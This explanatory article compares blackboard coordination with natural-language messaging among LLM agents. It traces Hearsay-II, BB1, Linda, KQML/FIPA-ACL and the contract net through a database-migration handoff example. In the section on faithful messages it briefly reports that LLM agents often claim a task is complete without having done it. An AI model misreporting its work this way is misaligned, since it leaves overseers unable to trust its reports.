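# Blackboard coordination and natural-language messages among language-model agents

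## What is being compared when blackboards are set against conversation?

A large language model is a program trained on a large amount of text to continue whatever text it receives. An LLM agent is a program in which such a model chooses actions, uses tools (such as web search or a database) and writes messages to carry out a task. Developers often put several agents on one job, creating a multi-agent system. One early example is ChatDev, which writes software. *Beyond Self-Talk*, a survey of such systems by Yan, Zhou and colleagues (2025), describes ChatDev's agents as taking the roles of designer, programmer and tester, with more senior agents managing them. Agents that work together need a way to share what they have found and done. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) considers it plausible that interactions between agents will eventually outnumber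 those that involve people.

The two classic ways for agents to share information are message passing, in which one agent sends information to a named recipient, and a blackboard, a shared store that all agents read and write to coordinate without addressing one another. Anthropic's manual *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes elements of both in the programming assistant Claude Code. Each agent in a team has a mailbox, which is a file under its own name, and to reach everybody an agent must write a separate message to each recipient. The team also has a task list, where each task is marked pending, in progress or completed. An agent that has finished its work can pick up the next unclaimed, unblocked task.

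The blackboard idea comes from Hearsay-II, a speech-understanding program of the 1970s. *Blackboard Systems*, Corkill's 1991 introduction, compares it to a group of human specialists sitting beside a large board. Someone writes the problem on the board, and the specialists watch for a chance to contribute. Each contribution may allow another specialist to add something, and this continues until they have a solution. In software, the specialists are modules called knowledge sources. Each acts when the board matches its trigger condition, and a control component decides which acts next. The knowledge sources need no information about one another.

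### Place and form

Recent papers tend to present the blackboard as the opposite of conversation. *ARIADNE* (2026), which describes a system for solving programming-contest problems, says that agents on a blackboard "interact indirectly through a shared, structured workspace rather than via direct communication". This description combines two choices: where the information goes ("shared") and what form it takes ("structured"). A structured message or entry follows a schema, which is a machine-checkable description of the fields it must have and the values they may take. The alternative is free prose. The two choices are independent, since a developer can fill a shared store with prose or send strictly formatted messages to named recipients.

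Corkill separated the choice to use a blackboard from the choice of what to write on it. He wrote that the blackboard model places no prior restriction on what goes on the board, and his imaginary specialists might use formulas, sentences or diagrams. But every specialist who needs an entry has to understand it, and jargon that only a few share limits what the others can do with an entry.

| | Structured | Free prose |
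|---|---|---|
| **To a named recipient** | Programs exchanging FIPA-ACL messages | AutoGen |
| **To a shared store** | Hearsay-II | LbMAS |

FIPA-ACL is a formal language that predates language models. It labels every message with the kind of act it is, such as a request. AutoGen is a framework in which LLM agents hold multi-turn conversations. *Why do AI agents communicate in human language?* (Zhou, Feng and colleagues, 2025) lists it among the systems that use natural language by default. In LbMAS, from *Exploring Advanced LLM Multi-Agent Systems Based on Blackboard Architecture* (Han and Zhang, 2025), agents have no direct contact. In each round, a control unit, itself a language model, picks some of the agents. Each of them receives the contents of the board as part of its prompt, and its output goes back on the board.

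LLM agents can also use the top left cell. In *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts*, Bollig, Függer and Nowak (2026) offer a language in which a developer specifies the pattern of messages between agents in advance. Their reason is that testing often misses deadlocks, where agents wait for each other forever, and messages of the wrong type.

Real systems don't always fit in one cell. Claude Code's mailboxes carry both plain text and structured messages, such as a request to shut down. *LLM-based Multi-Agent Blackboard System for Information Discovery in Data Science* (Salemi, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) describes a main agent that posts requests on a board all its helpers can read. The helpers answer on a separate board that only the main agent can read, so that they don't influence one another. Their answers therefore go, in effect, to one recipient, even though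 the requests are shared. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) describes a message bus, where agents publish events under a topic and a router delivers them to subscribers. The sender names no recipient, but findings don't accumulate on the bus for later readers either.

Surveys can also blur the distinction. Yan and colleagues sort systems into three "paradigms": message passing, blackboard and speech act (a message meant to make the recipient do something). ChatDev appears under two of them, which is unsurprising because "speech act" describes what a message is for, while the other two describe where it goes.

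### Why most LLM agents write prose

Nearly all the well-known LLM systems belong in the right-hand column, mostly for practical reasons. Language models read and write text, so two agents can exchange messages before anyone has designed a format for them. Zhou and colleagues add that people can read the exchanges, find faults in them and step in. The older options were unattractive for open-ended work. Formal agent languages had small vocabularies and brittle parsers, according to Yan and colleagues, while agents that learned to communicate through training mostly ended up with narrow, task-specific formats that people found hard to interpret. Prose can express almost anything, but it can be ambiguous. Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025), in *Contemporary Agent Technology*, ask how agents that rely on natural language will avoid the misreadings that formal languages were meant to prevent.

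### What else changes along with the board

A comparison between a blackboard and a conversation usually varies more than where information is kept and what form it takes, and often it also varies who decides what happens next. For Corkill, a shared store isn't enough to make a blackboard system. His extreme example of a system wrongly called a blackboard is a set of Fortran routines that share variables but have no separate control mechanism. Salemi and colleagues don't call a shared memory a blackboard if a coordinator assigns tasks to its users, because for them the point is that helpers volunteer. Anthropic's "shared state" pattern has no coordinator at all. *The Blackboard Is Back* (2026), a blog post on tianpan.co, criticizes modern agent teams for rebuilding the store but mostly leaving out the scheduler. These systems have only the store in common, so it seems best to use "blackboard"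 for the store and treat control separately.

Differences in how much information each agent sees are easier to overlook. An agent in LbMAS reads the whole board, while an agent that gets messages reads only what others chose to send it. If the first team scores higher, that may be largely because its agents read more. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, take this objection from Ao and colleagues, who showed that nobody can attribute a difference in performance to coordination itself when the two designs also differ in tools, retrieved material or transcript length. They argue that most published comparisons have this defect.

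Nechepurenko and Shuvalov compared five ways of organising agents on 100 questions from a prediction market, keeping the model, tools, prompt template and cap on output per call the same. After correction for multiple comparisons, no difference between any two of the five was statistically significant. A hundred questions and one model can't establish that organisation makes no difference, but the result is a reason to be careful with large effects from experiments that controlled less.

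### One handoff, written twice

Take a handoff between two agents. One has planned some work on a company's database and the other will carry it out. The planner writes:

> Priya owns the database migration; finish by Friday 18:00 UTC; do not touch the billing table until the backup is verified.

(A migration moves data into a new database or a new layout. Priya is the engineer who answers for this one.) Here is the same handoff as a record, in JSON, a common notation for data with named fields:

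```
{
  "from": "planner",
  "task": "database_migration",
  "owner": "priya",
  "deadline": "2026-12-11T18:00:00Z",
  "restrictions": [
    { "table": "billing",
      "deny": "write",
      "until": "backup_verified" }
  ]
}
```

The software that delivers the prose version handles it as a string of characters. It can check that the string isn't empty or search it for the word "billing", but that word would also appear in a message that lifts the ban. Checking anything more requires interpreting the sentence, which in practice usually means using another language model, and every later check then depends on that interpretation. Asking for a fixed format doesn't entirely remove the problem when the sender is a language model. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov note that a system can't assume a message will match the expected schema, only that it will come close most of the time.

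With the record, an ordinary program can reject the handoff if the deadline is missing or past. It can also look for "priya" in the staff list and confirm that the database has a table called billing. More usefully, it can sit between the second agent and the database and refuse any command that changes the billing table while the backup flag is false, even if the agent has lost track of the instruction.

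Filling in the fields also meant converting "Friday" to a date and deciding what "do not touch" forbids. It could forbid even reading the table, or only changing it, and the record uses the second meaning, perhaps wrongly. Both versions leave it unclear who verifies the backup.

Where a message is put matters as well as its form. Suppose a third agent tidies the company's tables every night. If the planner sends the handoff only to the migration agent, the tidying agent never learns about the ban on billing, however carefully the planner formatted the message. If the planner posts it to a shared store, the tidying agent can find it, provided that it looks. The store also keeps both sentences and structured records after the session ends. Bădică and colleagues point out that a fact in a prompt is available to a language model only for that query or session, whereas adding a statement to an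 old-style knowledge base changes a permanent record that developers can inspect and edit.

### Parseable, readable, faithful, attributable

"Reliable" is too vague a word for what people want from a handoff like this one. They might want at least four things, and a message can have any of them without the others.

A message is *parseable* if a program can read it. Part of a message can be parseable when the rest isn't. When Claude Code opens a mailbox file, it checks every entry, removes those that don't match the message format and delivers the rest. An entry that passes this check can still contain the sentence about Priya as plain text, so the program has parsed the entry's structure but not what the sentence means.

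A message is *readable* if a person can read it. The sentence is readable, and so is the record if the person can guess what "deny" means. A list of several thousand numbers would be parseable, but Priya could not make sense of it.

A message is *faithful* if it reflects what the sender found or did. No format guarantees this. If the planner had put 18 December in the deadline field by mistake, the record would pass every check above and the work would come in a week late. Reports of finished work can be wrong in the same way. Zhou and colleagues cite a finding by Cemri and colleagues that LLM agents frequently describe a task as complete without having carried out the action. The opposite error occurs in Claude Code's task list. According to its manual, agents sometimes fail to mark finished tasks as completed, which holds up every task that depends on them. The software accepts the outdated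 entry because "in progress" is a valid value for that field.

A message is *attributable* if its author is known. Each entry in the sample blackboard in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) has a value, an author, a time and a confidence score, and when entries conflict, the one with the higher confidence wins. The score defaults to 1.0, so an entry from an agent that doesn't set it overrides one from an agent that reports a doubt. An author field is only as reliable as whatever fills it in, and any agent could have typed "planner" in the record above. Claude Code instead tells the receiving agent, separately from the message, that the message came from another Claude session and not from the user. This matters most for permissions. If an agent receives a message that Priya has approved changes to the billing table, it needs to know whether Priya or another agent wrote it. In the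 mode where Claude Code screens actions automatically, it treats an approval relayed by another agent as untrusted.

The agent that last sent a claim may not be the one that first made it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends that developers attach an identifier to a task at the start and carry it through every delegation. Without one, finding the original cause of a failure becomes intractable once the task has passed through several agents.

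## How did blackboard systems coordinate, and what did they require of each entry?

Hearsay-II linked each claim on its blackboard to the evidence for it. The system was developed at Carnegie-Mellon University to answer spoken questions about a collection of computer science abstracts. Almost every entry on the board was a guess about what some stretch of the recording contained. A guess about a word rested on guesses about syllables, which rested on guesses about sounds, and any of these could be wrong. *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System* (Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, 1980) attributes the errors partly to the speaker and the room, and partly to the incomplete theories of speech that programs rely on. If a program can't tell "till" from "tell" and, elsewhere in the same phrase, "rings" from "brings", it has four possible phrases to consider. The board therefore had to hold contradictory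 guesses until other evidence ruled some of them out.

### What was on the board

The developers divided the board into levels. The lowest held measurements of the sound, and above it came segments (short stretches of similar sound), syllables, words, word sequences and phrases. Each entry, which they called a hypothesis, belonged to one level. Here is one from the word level, laid out as a record:

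```
level:   word
label:   FEIGENBAUM
time:    0.72 to 1.50 seconds
rating:  80
```

The label had to come from a set fixed for that level, which for words was a 1,011-word vocabulary. The rating, from 0 to 100, estimated how credible the hypothesis was. Links connected a hypothesis to the ones that had suggested it. A program could compare the times of two different words to see whether they covered the same stretch of the recording, which made them rivals, or met end to end, which meant they might belong to the same phrase.

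Each knowledge source had a trigger condition and an action that created or changed hypotheses. The knowledge source that turned syllables into words ran when syllables appeared on the board, regardless of which module had put them there.

Usually many modules could act at once, so Hearsay-II's control component, the scheduler, chose which action to run next. When a module's condition was met, the module gave the scheduler the hypotheses that met it and a short standardised description of what the action would probably add. The scheduler used these and the state of the board to calculate a priority for every waiting action, then ran the one with the highest priority. It needed no knowledge of phonetics or grammar to do this. A monitor then noted what had changed on the board and queued any module that might now be able to act.

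### One question in 39 steps

Erman and colleagues follow the program through a single question, "Are any by Feigenbaum and Feldman?", which lasted 2.25 seconds. The speaker already had a list of articles and wanted to know which were by those two authors. These are the main modules involved:

| Knowledge source | What triggered it | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| SEG | Measurements of a new recording | Added segments |
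| POM | New segments | Added possible syllables |
| MOW | New syllables | Added possible words |
| WORD-SEQ | New words | Added short word sequences |
| PARSE | A new word sequence | Added a phrase if the grammar allowed it |
| PREDICT | A new phrase | Listed words that could come just before or after it |
| VERIFY | A list of predicted words | Kept those that fitted the sound |
| CONCAT | A verified word | Joined it to the phrase |
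| RPOL | Any new or changed hypothesis | Rated it |
| STOP | A complete sentence, or a stalled search | Discarded weak rivals, or ended the search |

SEG cut the recording into segments and estimated how well each one matched 98 speech sounds. POM derived syllables from these, and MOW looked the syllables up in a pronunciation dictionary and posted 90 words. Only four were right: "are", "by", "and" and "Feldman". The other two words in the question, "any" and "Feigenbaum", weren't on the board.

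WORD-SEQ looked for words that were next to each other in the recording and that the grammar allowed to be neighbours. It posted four candidates, of which two were correct: "are" at the start of the question (rated 97) and "and Feldman" at the end (90). The other two, "eight" (85) and "Shaw and Marvin" (75), were wrong, but the grammar allowed both as fragments of English, so PARSE passed all four.

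The program then worked outward from the fragments. The grammar allowed 292 words after "are", and VERIFY rejected 277 of them because they didn't fit the sound. The highest-rated of the remaining 15 was "Reddy", the surname of one of the program's developers, at 85. The correct word, "any", got 65. CONCAT made a phrase from each, and "are Reddy" (91) was rated higher than "are any" (86). A program that always extended the highest-rated phrase would have extended the wrong one here, at least for a while.

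Neither new word had a high enough rating for the scheduler to pursue its phrase immediately, so it turned to the fragments elsewhere in the recording. Work on "Eight" produced nothing useful. The grammar allowed 100 words before "and Feldman", and "Feigenbaum" scored highest of those that fitted the sound, with 80. That is lower than the 85 for "Reddy", but the scheduler also took length into account, and "Feigenbaum" is much longer. CONCAT built "Feigenbaum and Feldman", and the same cycle of predicting, verifying and joining continued to the left. The phrase scored 84 with "by" in front, which was the correct reading, and 83 with "about", "cite" or "not".

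At step 25, CONCAT added "any" in front of "by". "Any" was also the last word of "are any", a phrase that had been on the blackboard unused since step 13, so CONCAT merged the two phrases into a complete sentence with a rating of 85. Corkill gives this kind of case as a reason for keeping contributions on a blackboard even when they have no immediate use, since their value may become clear only after other parts of the problem are further along.

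The search continued after that, because the first complete sentence was not guaranteed to be the best one. STOP discarded several dozen weaker hypotheses, and the program spent another eleven steps on phrases such as "are Reddy cited by" and "are you always", none of which led to a better sentence. At step 38 STOP accepted the existing sentence, and a last module turned it into a database query to narrow the current list to articles by Feigenbaum and Feldman.

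### Accuracy, and a rival without a blackboard

The developers tested the finished Hearsay-II system on 23 sentences it had never processed before, all from one speaker. It produced the wrong query for 9 percent of them and got at least one word wrong in 19 percent. DARPA, the US defence research agency that funded the work, had asked for a vocabulary of about 1,000 words and less than 10 percent of sentences misunderstood. Hearsay-II met that target, but one more misunderstood sentence would have raised its error rate to 13 percent.

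In an earlier experiment, the developers ran every triggered action in turn with no priorities, and the program got at least one word wrong in 48 percent of sentences. With the scheduler choosing the order of actions, the error rate was 29 percent and the program used less than half the processing time.

But the scheduler depended on accurate ratings. The developers first let it pursue promising hypotheses at every level, which did harm at the lower levels. A correct word typically ranked between fourth and fifth among about 20 wrong ones, so the top-rated word was a poor guide to where to look next. The developers eventually ran the lower levels in a fixed order, finishing each before starting the next, and let the scheduler choose freely only once there were word sequences, whose ratings were more reliable.

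A second Carnegie-Mellon program, HARPY, did better than Hearsay-II on the same sentences, misunderstanding 5 percent and using about a third of the computing. Its developers had compiled the vocabulary, grammar and pronunciation rules in advance into one network of 15,000 nodes. HARPY searched this network for the path that best matched the sound, instead of using separate modules and a blackboard to identify words. Erman and colleagues attribute some of the difference to more tuning and to better rules for how words run together, which Hearsay-II could have borrowed. They also concede that HARPY's efficient search let it keep weak-looking candidates for longer, so it was less likely to discard the right answer.

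The case for the blackboard therefore rests more on how easily the developers could change the system than on its accuracy. The first complete set of modules, ready in January 1976, got more than 90 percent of sentences wrong with a vocabulary of only 250 words. By September the developers had a substantially different set running on the same framework. They believed that using the framework took less work than building each version separately. That is plausible, although they had no second team building the versions separately for comparison.

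### Who decides what happens next?

A control component has to judge which contribution would help most, but if it contained the expertise of every module, adding a module would mean rewriting the control component too. In Corkill's account, each triggered module (or "knowledge source") therefore gives the control component a quick estimate before doing the work. The estimate covers what the module would contribute, how good the result would be and how much computation it would take.

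Hearsay-II already used the blackboard for a little of its control. One module posted goals for how many words MOW should propose in each part of the recording, and raised the number if the search stalled. The developers could make the later stages of the search run from left to right by changing this module to post goals only for the beginning of the recording. The rest of the strategy was in the scheduler's formula and its numerical settings, which they tuned on practice runs and then did not change.

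In 1985 Barbara Hayes-Roth proposed moving the whole strategy onto a blackboard. She called choosing the next action the control problem, and argued that a system should work on it the same way it works on its main task. Her architecture, BB1, has one blackboard for the task and another for control. Control knowledge sources write decisions, such as an overall strategy or a current focus, on the control blackboard and can replace them as work proceeds. A simple scheduler then rates each pending action by how well it fits the current decisions. If Hearsay-II had worked this way, one decision might have been "extend the longest phrase first", and a control knowledge source could have withdrawn it once that phrase stopped growing.

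Johnson and Hayes-Roth (1987), in *Integrating Diverse Reasoning Methods in the BB1 Blackboard Control Architecture*, showed that one system could combine several ways of choosing actions. Their example was PROTEAN, which worked out the structure of proteins. It could follow a plan from a general strategy down to particular steps, take opportunities as they arose, and reason backward from a goal, choosing a step because it would make another useful step possible.

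A control board also makes a system easier to inspect, since a person can look up which decision led to an action. But the decisions on it, like hypotheses about words, must still be in a form that a program can apply, because the scheduler has to calculate how well an action fits a decision such as "extend the longest phrase first".

### What carried over to other problems

Nii (1986), in *The Blackboard Model of Problem Solving and the Evolution of Blackboard Architectures*, distinguishes the blackboard model, which is the general idea, from the blackboard framework, which describes the parts in enough detail to guide someone building a system. Her second article, *Blackboard Application Systems, Blackboard Systems and a Knowledge Engineering Perspective*, divides finished programs into application systems, in which the machinery is mixed with knowledge of one subject, and skeletal systems,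 which provide the machinery and leave users to add the knowledge.

Researchers also used levels, triggers and a scheduler to interpret images and to work out protein structures from X-ray data, but each group had to decide for itself what the levels were and what could go on them. Sometimes the layout of the board had to change too. A model of planning that Erman and colleagues describe divided the board into five areas, because planners make several different kinds of decision. One area held the plan itself, and another held decisions about how to allocate effort.

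The Space Telescope Science Institute (STScI, 2012) used a blackboard to keep a pipeline for Hubble data running. In the existing system, a controller needed the destination of every message, and if a recipient failed, control of the whole system became ambiguous. Keeping and recovering control affected the pipeline's throughput as much as the number of observations did. A shared store appealed to STScI even if all it did was decouple the processes.

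Blackboards still didn't become common. Corkill reports two explanations that Lee Erman, one of Hearsay-II's designers, offered in 1989: the advantages appear only on complicated problems, and developers who have used a blackboard to understand a problem can often rebuild the program without one. HARPY fits the second explanation rather well. Corkill accepts that some applications had been rebuilt this way, but thinks others stay complicated enough to need a scheduler. He also blames the lack of ready-made software, which forced each team to build its own from scratch. He had founded a company that sold such software, so he wasn't a neutral judge, but the complaint is believable.

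Most of Hearsay-II's modules did their internal work in private data structures designed for the purpose. When the developers tried to make modules carry out these internal steps through the blackboard, the attempts either failed or slowed the program intolerably. The blackboard's common format was useful mainly for communication between modules.

### Tuple spaces

Linda, which David Gelernter introduced in 1985, uses a shared store with far less machinery around it. It is a small set of operations that a programmer adds to an existing language so that programs running in parallel can coordinate. The store is called a tuple space, and an entry is a tuple, meaning an ordered list of values. Two of the words from the Feigenbaum example would look like this, with times in hundredths of a second:

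```
("word", "BY",    52, 72, 80)
("word", "ABOUT", 48, 72, 75)
```

A program adds a tuple with the operation *out*. To retrieve one, it supplies a pattern in which some fields are fixed and others are blanks of a stated type. The pattern below asks for any word that ends at 0.72 seconds, which is where "Feigenbaum" begins:

```
("word", ?label, ?start, 72, ?rating)
```

The operation *read* returns a copy of a matching tuple, while *in* also removes the tuple from the store. If nothing matches, the program waits until something does. Programs can coordinate a lot of work just by waiting for tuples and removing them. For example, idle programs can all wait for a tuple that describes a task, but only one of them can remove it, so no two will take the same task.

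Both tuples above match the pattern, and Linda may return either, because it has no scheduler and doesn't treat the last field as a rating. A pattern can specify an exact value or match any value of a given type, but it can't select the highest rating or everything above 78. A program that needs such comparisons has to retrieve the tuples and make them itself.

Matching by position also leaves little room for mistakes. If the writer forgets the rating, the tuple has four fields and the pattern has five, so the reader keeps waiting, with no error message. Swapping the start time and the rating is in a way worse. Both are whole numbers, so the tuple still matches, and the reader takes the rating of 80 as the word's start time.

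### What an entry had to have

These designs chose the next action in quite different ways, but they all relied on programs being able to use an entry without further interpretation. Each entry therefore had to meet five requirements, though Linda could work without the fourth.

- Known types. A Hearsay-II module registered its interest in particular kinds of change, such as a new syllable. If somebody had added an entry of a kind that no module had registered for, it would have stayed on the board without triggering any specialist to build on it.
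- A shared representation. In HWIM, a speech system from the company Bolt Beranek and Newman, modules exchanged data in formats made for particular modules. Anyone adding a new module had to adopt an existing format or alter every module that would deal with the new one. Corkill notes that a common format has a price as well, because a specialised one can express more.
- Addressable parts. A module looking for the word before "Feigenbaum" needs the end times as separate values that it can search. On a large board it also needs a way to avoid reading everything, so designers divided boards into regions and sorted the entries within them.
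- Comparable ratings. A score of 80 from one module has to mean about the same as 80 from another, or the scheduler will favour whichever module is more generous. Hearsay-II combined ratings by improvised rules. HWIM's developers measured how often each module's scores had been right on test data, and used Bayes' theorem (the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence) to combine them.
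- Cheap trigger tests. It would have taken too long to run every module's full condition after every change. Hearsay-II first checked only whether the change was of a kind that a module had registered for, and the module examined the board in detail only if it was. This saves time only when the first check is much cheaper than the second, as it is when a program can find out what kind of entry it has by looking at a single field.

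## How did classical agents exchange messages, and why did their languages not spread?

Hearsay-II's modules were parts of one program run by one scheduler, so they never had to request help from each other or refuse a task. Programs that belong to different organisations need to do both. In the 1990s, researchers designed formal languages for messages between such programs, called agent communication languages. The two best known, KQML and FIPA-ACL, are both based on an idea from the philosophy of language.

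### From speech acts to message fields

J. L. Austin and John Searle, the philosophers who developed speech-act theory, treated speaking as a kind of action. A registrar who pronounces a couple married changes their legal status by saying so. The theory distinguishes an utterance's content, the act the speaker performs with it, and its effect on the listener. "The backup is verified" and "Is the backup verified?" have nearly the same content, but one is a statement and the other a question. A speaker has still made a request even if the listener ignores it.

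In an agent communication language, a separate label called the performative identifies the act, and a program can read it without analysing the content. KQML (Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language) came out of a DARPA project, started around 1990, on sharing knowledge between programs. In an example from *Agent Communication Languages* (Labrou, Finin and Peng, 1999), an agent called joe asks a server for the price of an IBM share. The performative is `ask-one`, and the content is a pattern with a blank where the price belongs. The server replies with a `tell` that contains the price, 14. KQML software ignores the content except to find where it ends, so it can deliver messages on any subject and in any notation.

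FIPA, the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, was an association of companies and universities that wanted an official standard. It changed its original syntax to match KQML's, so messages in the two languages look alike. The handoff about Priya's database migration might look like this in FIPA-ACL:

```
(request
  :sender (agent-identifier :name planner)
  :receiver (set (agent-identifier :name migrator))
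  :content
    "((action (agent-identifier :name migrator)
       (migrate :database company-db
                :owner priya
                :deadline 20261211T180000000Z
                :no-write billing
                :until backup-verified)))"
  :language fipa-sl
  :ontology db-operations
  :protocol fipa-request
  :conversation-id planner-0417
  :reply-with handoff1)
```

The performative is `request`, and the content describes an action for the migration agent. The `language` field identifies the notation of the content, here FIPA's own Semantic Language. The `ontology` field names the agreed vocabulary that defines words such as `migrate` and `no-write`. Without that vocabulary, the migration agent could parse the content but couldn't determine whether `no-write` also rules out deleting a row. The `conversation-id` lets the two agents keep this exchange separate from their others,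 and a reply would quote `handoff1` to show which message it answers. The *ACL Message Structure Specification* (FIPA, 2002) lists 13 fields and requires only the performative, but it doesn't guarantee that programs which omit other fields will be able to work together.

The translation from prose is a little forced because a FIPA message has one performative, while Priya's sentence does three things: she states that she owns the migration, requests some work and forbids something. None of FIPA's 22 performatives expresses a prohibition, so the ban on billing had to go into the task description, where whether it is binding depends entirely on the ontology.

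FIPA-ACL does deal well with unfamiliar vocabulary. If the migration agent doesn't recognise `db-operations`, it can reply with `not-understood`, quote the message and give the unknown ontology as the reason. This is the only performative that every compliant agent must support. By contrast, a program waiting for a Linda tuple with the wrong number of fields would have kept waiting.

### What "inform" means

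A performative helps only if both programs take it to mean the same thing. FIPA (2002), in its *Communicative Act Library Specification*, therefore defines each one in a logic of beliefs and intentions. This is the definition of `inform`:

```
<i, inform(j, φ)>
  FP:  B_i φ  ∧  ¬B_i (Bif_j φ ∨ Uif_j φ)
  RE:  B_j φ
```

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| i, j | The sender and the receiver |
| φ | The content, which is a statement that can be true or false |
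| FP | Feasibility preconditions: what must hold for i to send the message properly |
| RE | Rational effect: what i can hope to bring about by sending it |
| B_i φ | i believes φ |
| U_i φ | i is uncertain about φ, but thinks it more likely true than false |
| Bif_j φ | j believes φ, or believes that φ is false |
| Uif_j φ | j is uncertain, but leans toward φ or toward its opposite |
| ∧, ∨, ¬ | And, or, not |

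Suppose a backup agent sends the migration agent an `inform` with the content "the backup is verified". The preconditions require the backup agent to believe this and not to believe that the migration agent already has a view on it. The intended effect is that the migration agent comes to believe it too, but FIPA doesn't guarantee this, since the receiver may not trust the sender.

The second precondition doesn't require the backup agent to find out what the migration agent thinks. The backup agent only has to avoid `inform` if it already believes that the migration agent has an opinion. For those cases FIPA provides `confirm`, for when the receiver is uncertain, and `disconfirm`, for correcting a false belief. This keeps the definitions from overlapping, but it also excludes some ordinary uses of language. People often end a negotiation by repeating what they have agreed ("so the deadline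 is Friday"). An agent can't do this with `inform`, because it believes that the other agent already knows.

KQML's `tell` resembles its FIPA-ACL counterpart, but Labrou and Finin's definition also requires the sender to know that the receiver wants to know whether the content is true. An agent that discovered a corrupted backup could not `tell` anyone who hadn't asked. Labrou and colleagues suggest adding a performative, `proactive-tell`, for such cases. They also conclude that exact translation between KQML and FIPA-ACL is impossible in general, even though the same parser could read both.

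### The contract net

Messages usually belong to longer exchanges. FIPA advises developers to use its performatives within an interaction protocol, which sets what kinds of message can follow one another. FIPA calls working from the formal definitions alone "an extremely ambitious undertaking". One of its standard protocols is a version of the contract net, which is older than either language.

In *The Contract Net Protocol*, Smith (1980) designed the contract net for networks of processors with no shared memory and no central controller. Hearsay-II had a single scheduler, but in the contract net, whichever agent has a task to give away collects the offers for it. Smith calls this agent the manager and the one that does the work the contractor. An agent can be both at once, for different tasks.

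Suppose the planner wants another agent to copy a 600-gigabyte table of customers. It broadcasts an announcement, which in simplified form might be:

```
type:         TASK ANNOUNCEMENT
contract:     17
task:         copy a table, 600 GB
eligibility:  must have write access to the new database
bid:          give copying speed and any program required
expires:      12:00
```

Agents without write access ignore it. The others rank it against any other announcements they have received, and an idle agent bids on the task it prefers. By noon the planner has three bids:

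| Bidder | Speed | Time to copy | Needs from the planner | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 GB per hour | 6 hours | Nothing | 6 hours |
| B | 200 GB per hour | 3 hours | A conversion program, which takes 1 hour to install | 4 hours |
| C | 120 GB per hour | 5 hours | Nothing | 5 hours |

The planner picks B and attaches the conversion program to the award message. After copying the table, B sends a report with the result. B could also have split the table into parts and announced those as tasks, which would have made it a manager as well as a contractor.

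Both sides choose in this process. Smith's example is a network that tracks vehicles over a wide area. Managers look for sensors of various types that are well spread out, while each sensor looks for a manager close by. Each sensor bids to the nearest manager it has heard from, waiting until just before that manager's deadline. Each manager then selects a set of bidders that covers its area.

Smith made bids binding, which can lead to bad allocations. Suppose B had also bid on another job that takes three hours, and that award arrived first. B would work through its awards in order and finish the copying after seven hours, two hours later than C would have. Smith knew that allowing refusals would prevent this, but it would have required at least one more message for every contract. Managers also don't notify losing bidders, to save messages. A manager that receives no bids can ask for immediate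 replies to learn whether the other agents are busy, are ineligible or have ranked the task too low.

FIPA's version uses the performatives `cfp` (call for proposals), `propose` and `accept-proposal`, and `reject-proposal` for losing bidders. In FIPA's example of a `cfp`, one agent invites another to sell it 50 boxes of plums for a price below 10. The formal definition of `cfp` covers only proposals with a single variable, such as this price. It doesn't cover the bids above, which have two variables, the speed and the program needed.

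Smith's protocol needs no theory of belief, because B can be held to its bid without anyone knowing what B believes. But Smith left its users to work out what words should go in each slot, which he acknowledged was difficult.

### Can anyone check what a program believes?

Suppose the migration agent changes the billing table after receiving the `inform` about the backup, and Priya then finds that the backup is empty. Under FIPA's definition, the backup agent misused `inform` if it didn't believe what it sent, or if it thought the migration agent already had a view. The false statement alone doesn't show misuse, because the agent may have followed the rules if a faulty check had convinced it that the backup was good. To decide whether it misused `inform`, somebody has to establish what the program believed.

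According to *Speech-Act Based Communication in Agent Programming*, Michael Wooldridge and Munindar Singh both raised this objection in 1998. *Verifying that Agents Implement a Communication Language* (Wooldridge, 1999) restates it as a testing problem in which the tester is given a program and a language definition and must determine whether the program respects the definition whenever it sends a message. The syntax is trivial to check, but checking the preconditions requires a way of attributing beliefs to programs, and nobody had one for the kind of beliefs FIPA used.

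Inspecting an agent's program does little to show whether the agent believes what it sends. A programmer could have the agent add every statement to a list named `beliefs` just before sending it, which would prove nothing. Most programs have no such list, and FIPA did not require one. It allowed an agent's goals and intentions to exist only implicitly, in the call stack and programming assumptions of a simple program. This meant ordinary software could use the standard, but testers had nothing definite to examine. FIPA conceded that it had not solved conformance testing.

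Wooldridge's solution was to replace belief with a kind of knowledge defined in terms of program states. An agent knows something if it is true in every possible state of the whole system in which the agent's own state is the same as it is now. Suppose the backup agent sets a flag called `checksum_ok` before it sends its `inform`. If the backup is good in every possible state where that flag is set and the rest of the agent's state is the same, the agent knows that the backup is good. If a bug can set the flag for an empty backup and leave the rest of the agent's state the same, the agent doesn't know, and its `inform` breaks the rule. People can prove or disprove this from the code, but they also need the other agents' code, because it helps determine which states are possible. A company that receives messages from a competitor's agent is unlikely to have that agent's code.

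Wooldridge offered his language only as a proof of concept, but its `refrain` performative suits the running example better than anything in FIPA-ACL. An agent uses `refrain` to commit to not performing an action until some condition becomes true. The migration agent could use it to promise not to write to billing until the backup is verified.

*Speech-Act Based Communication in Agent Programming* deals with the problem within one programming language, AgentSpeak, in which an agent's beliefs are explicit parts of the program. An inspector can look them up, but only if the agent is written in AgentSpeak.

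FIPA's definitions also assume that agents are sincere. A footnote in the specification excludes cases where an agent might have reasons not to be, such as protecting confidential information. This is a serious gap in a language meant for negotiation between companies.

### Defining messages by public commitments

Other researchers stopped defining messages by the sender's state of mind. Pitt and Mamdani (1999) defined them through protocols in *A Protocol-Based Semantics for an Agent Communication Language*, and used mental attitudes to explain how an agent gets from its view of a message's content to its response. Singh proposed defining messages by the commitments they create between agents, which anyone who sees the messages can track.

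A commitment has a debtor, who owes something, and a creditor, to whom it is owed. It can also have a condition. The planner's request on Monday creates no commitment, because the migration agent is free to refuse. When the migration agent replies with an `agree`, it creates this one:

```
debtor:     migrator
creditor:   planner
condition:  the backup is verified
owed:       billing table moved by Friday 18:00 UTC
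```

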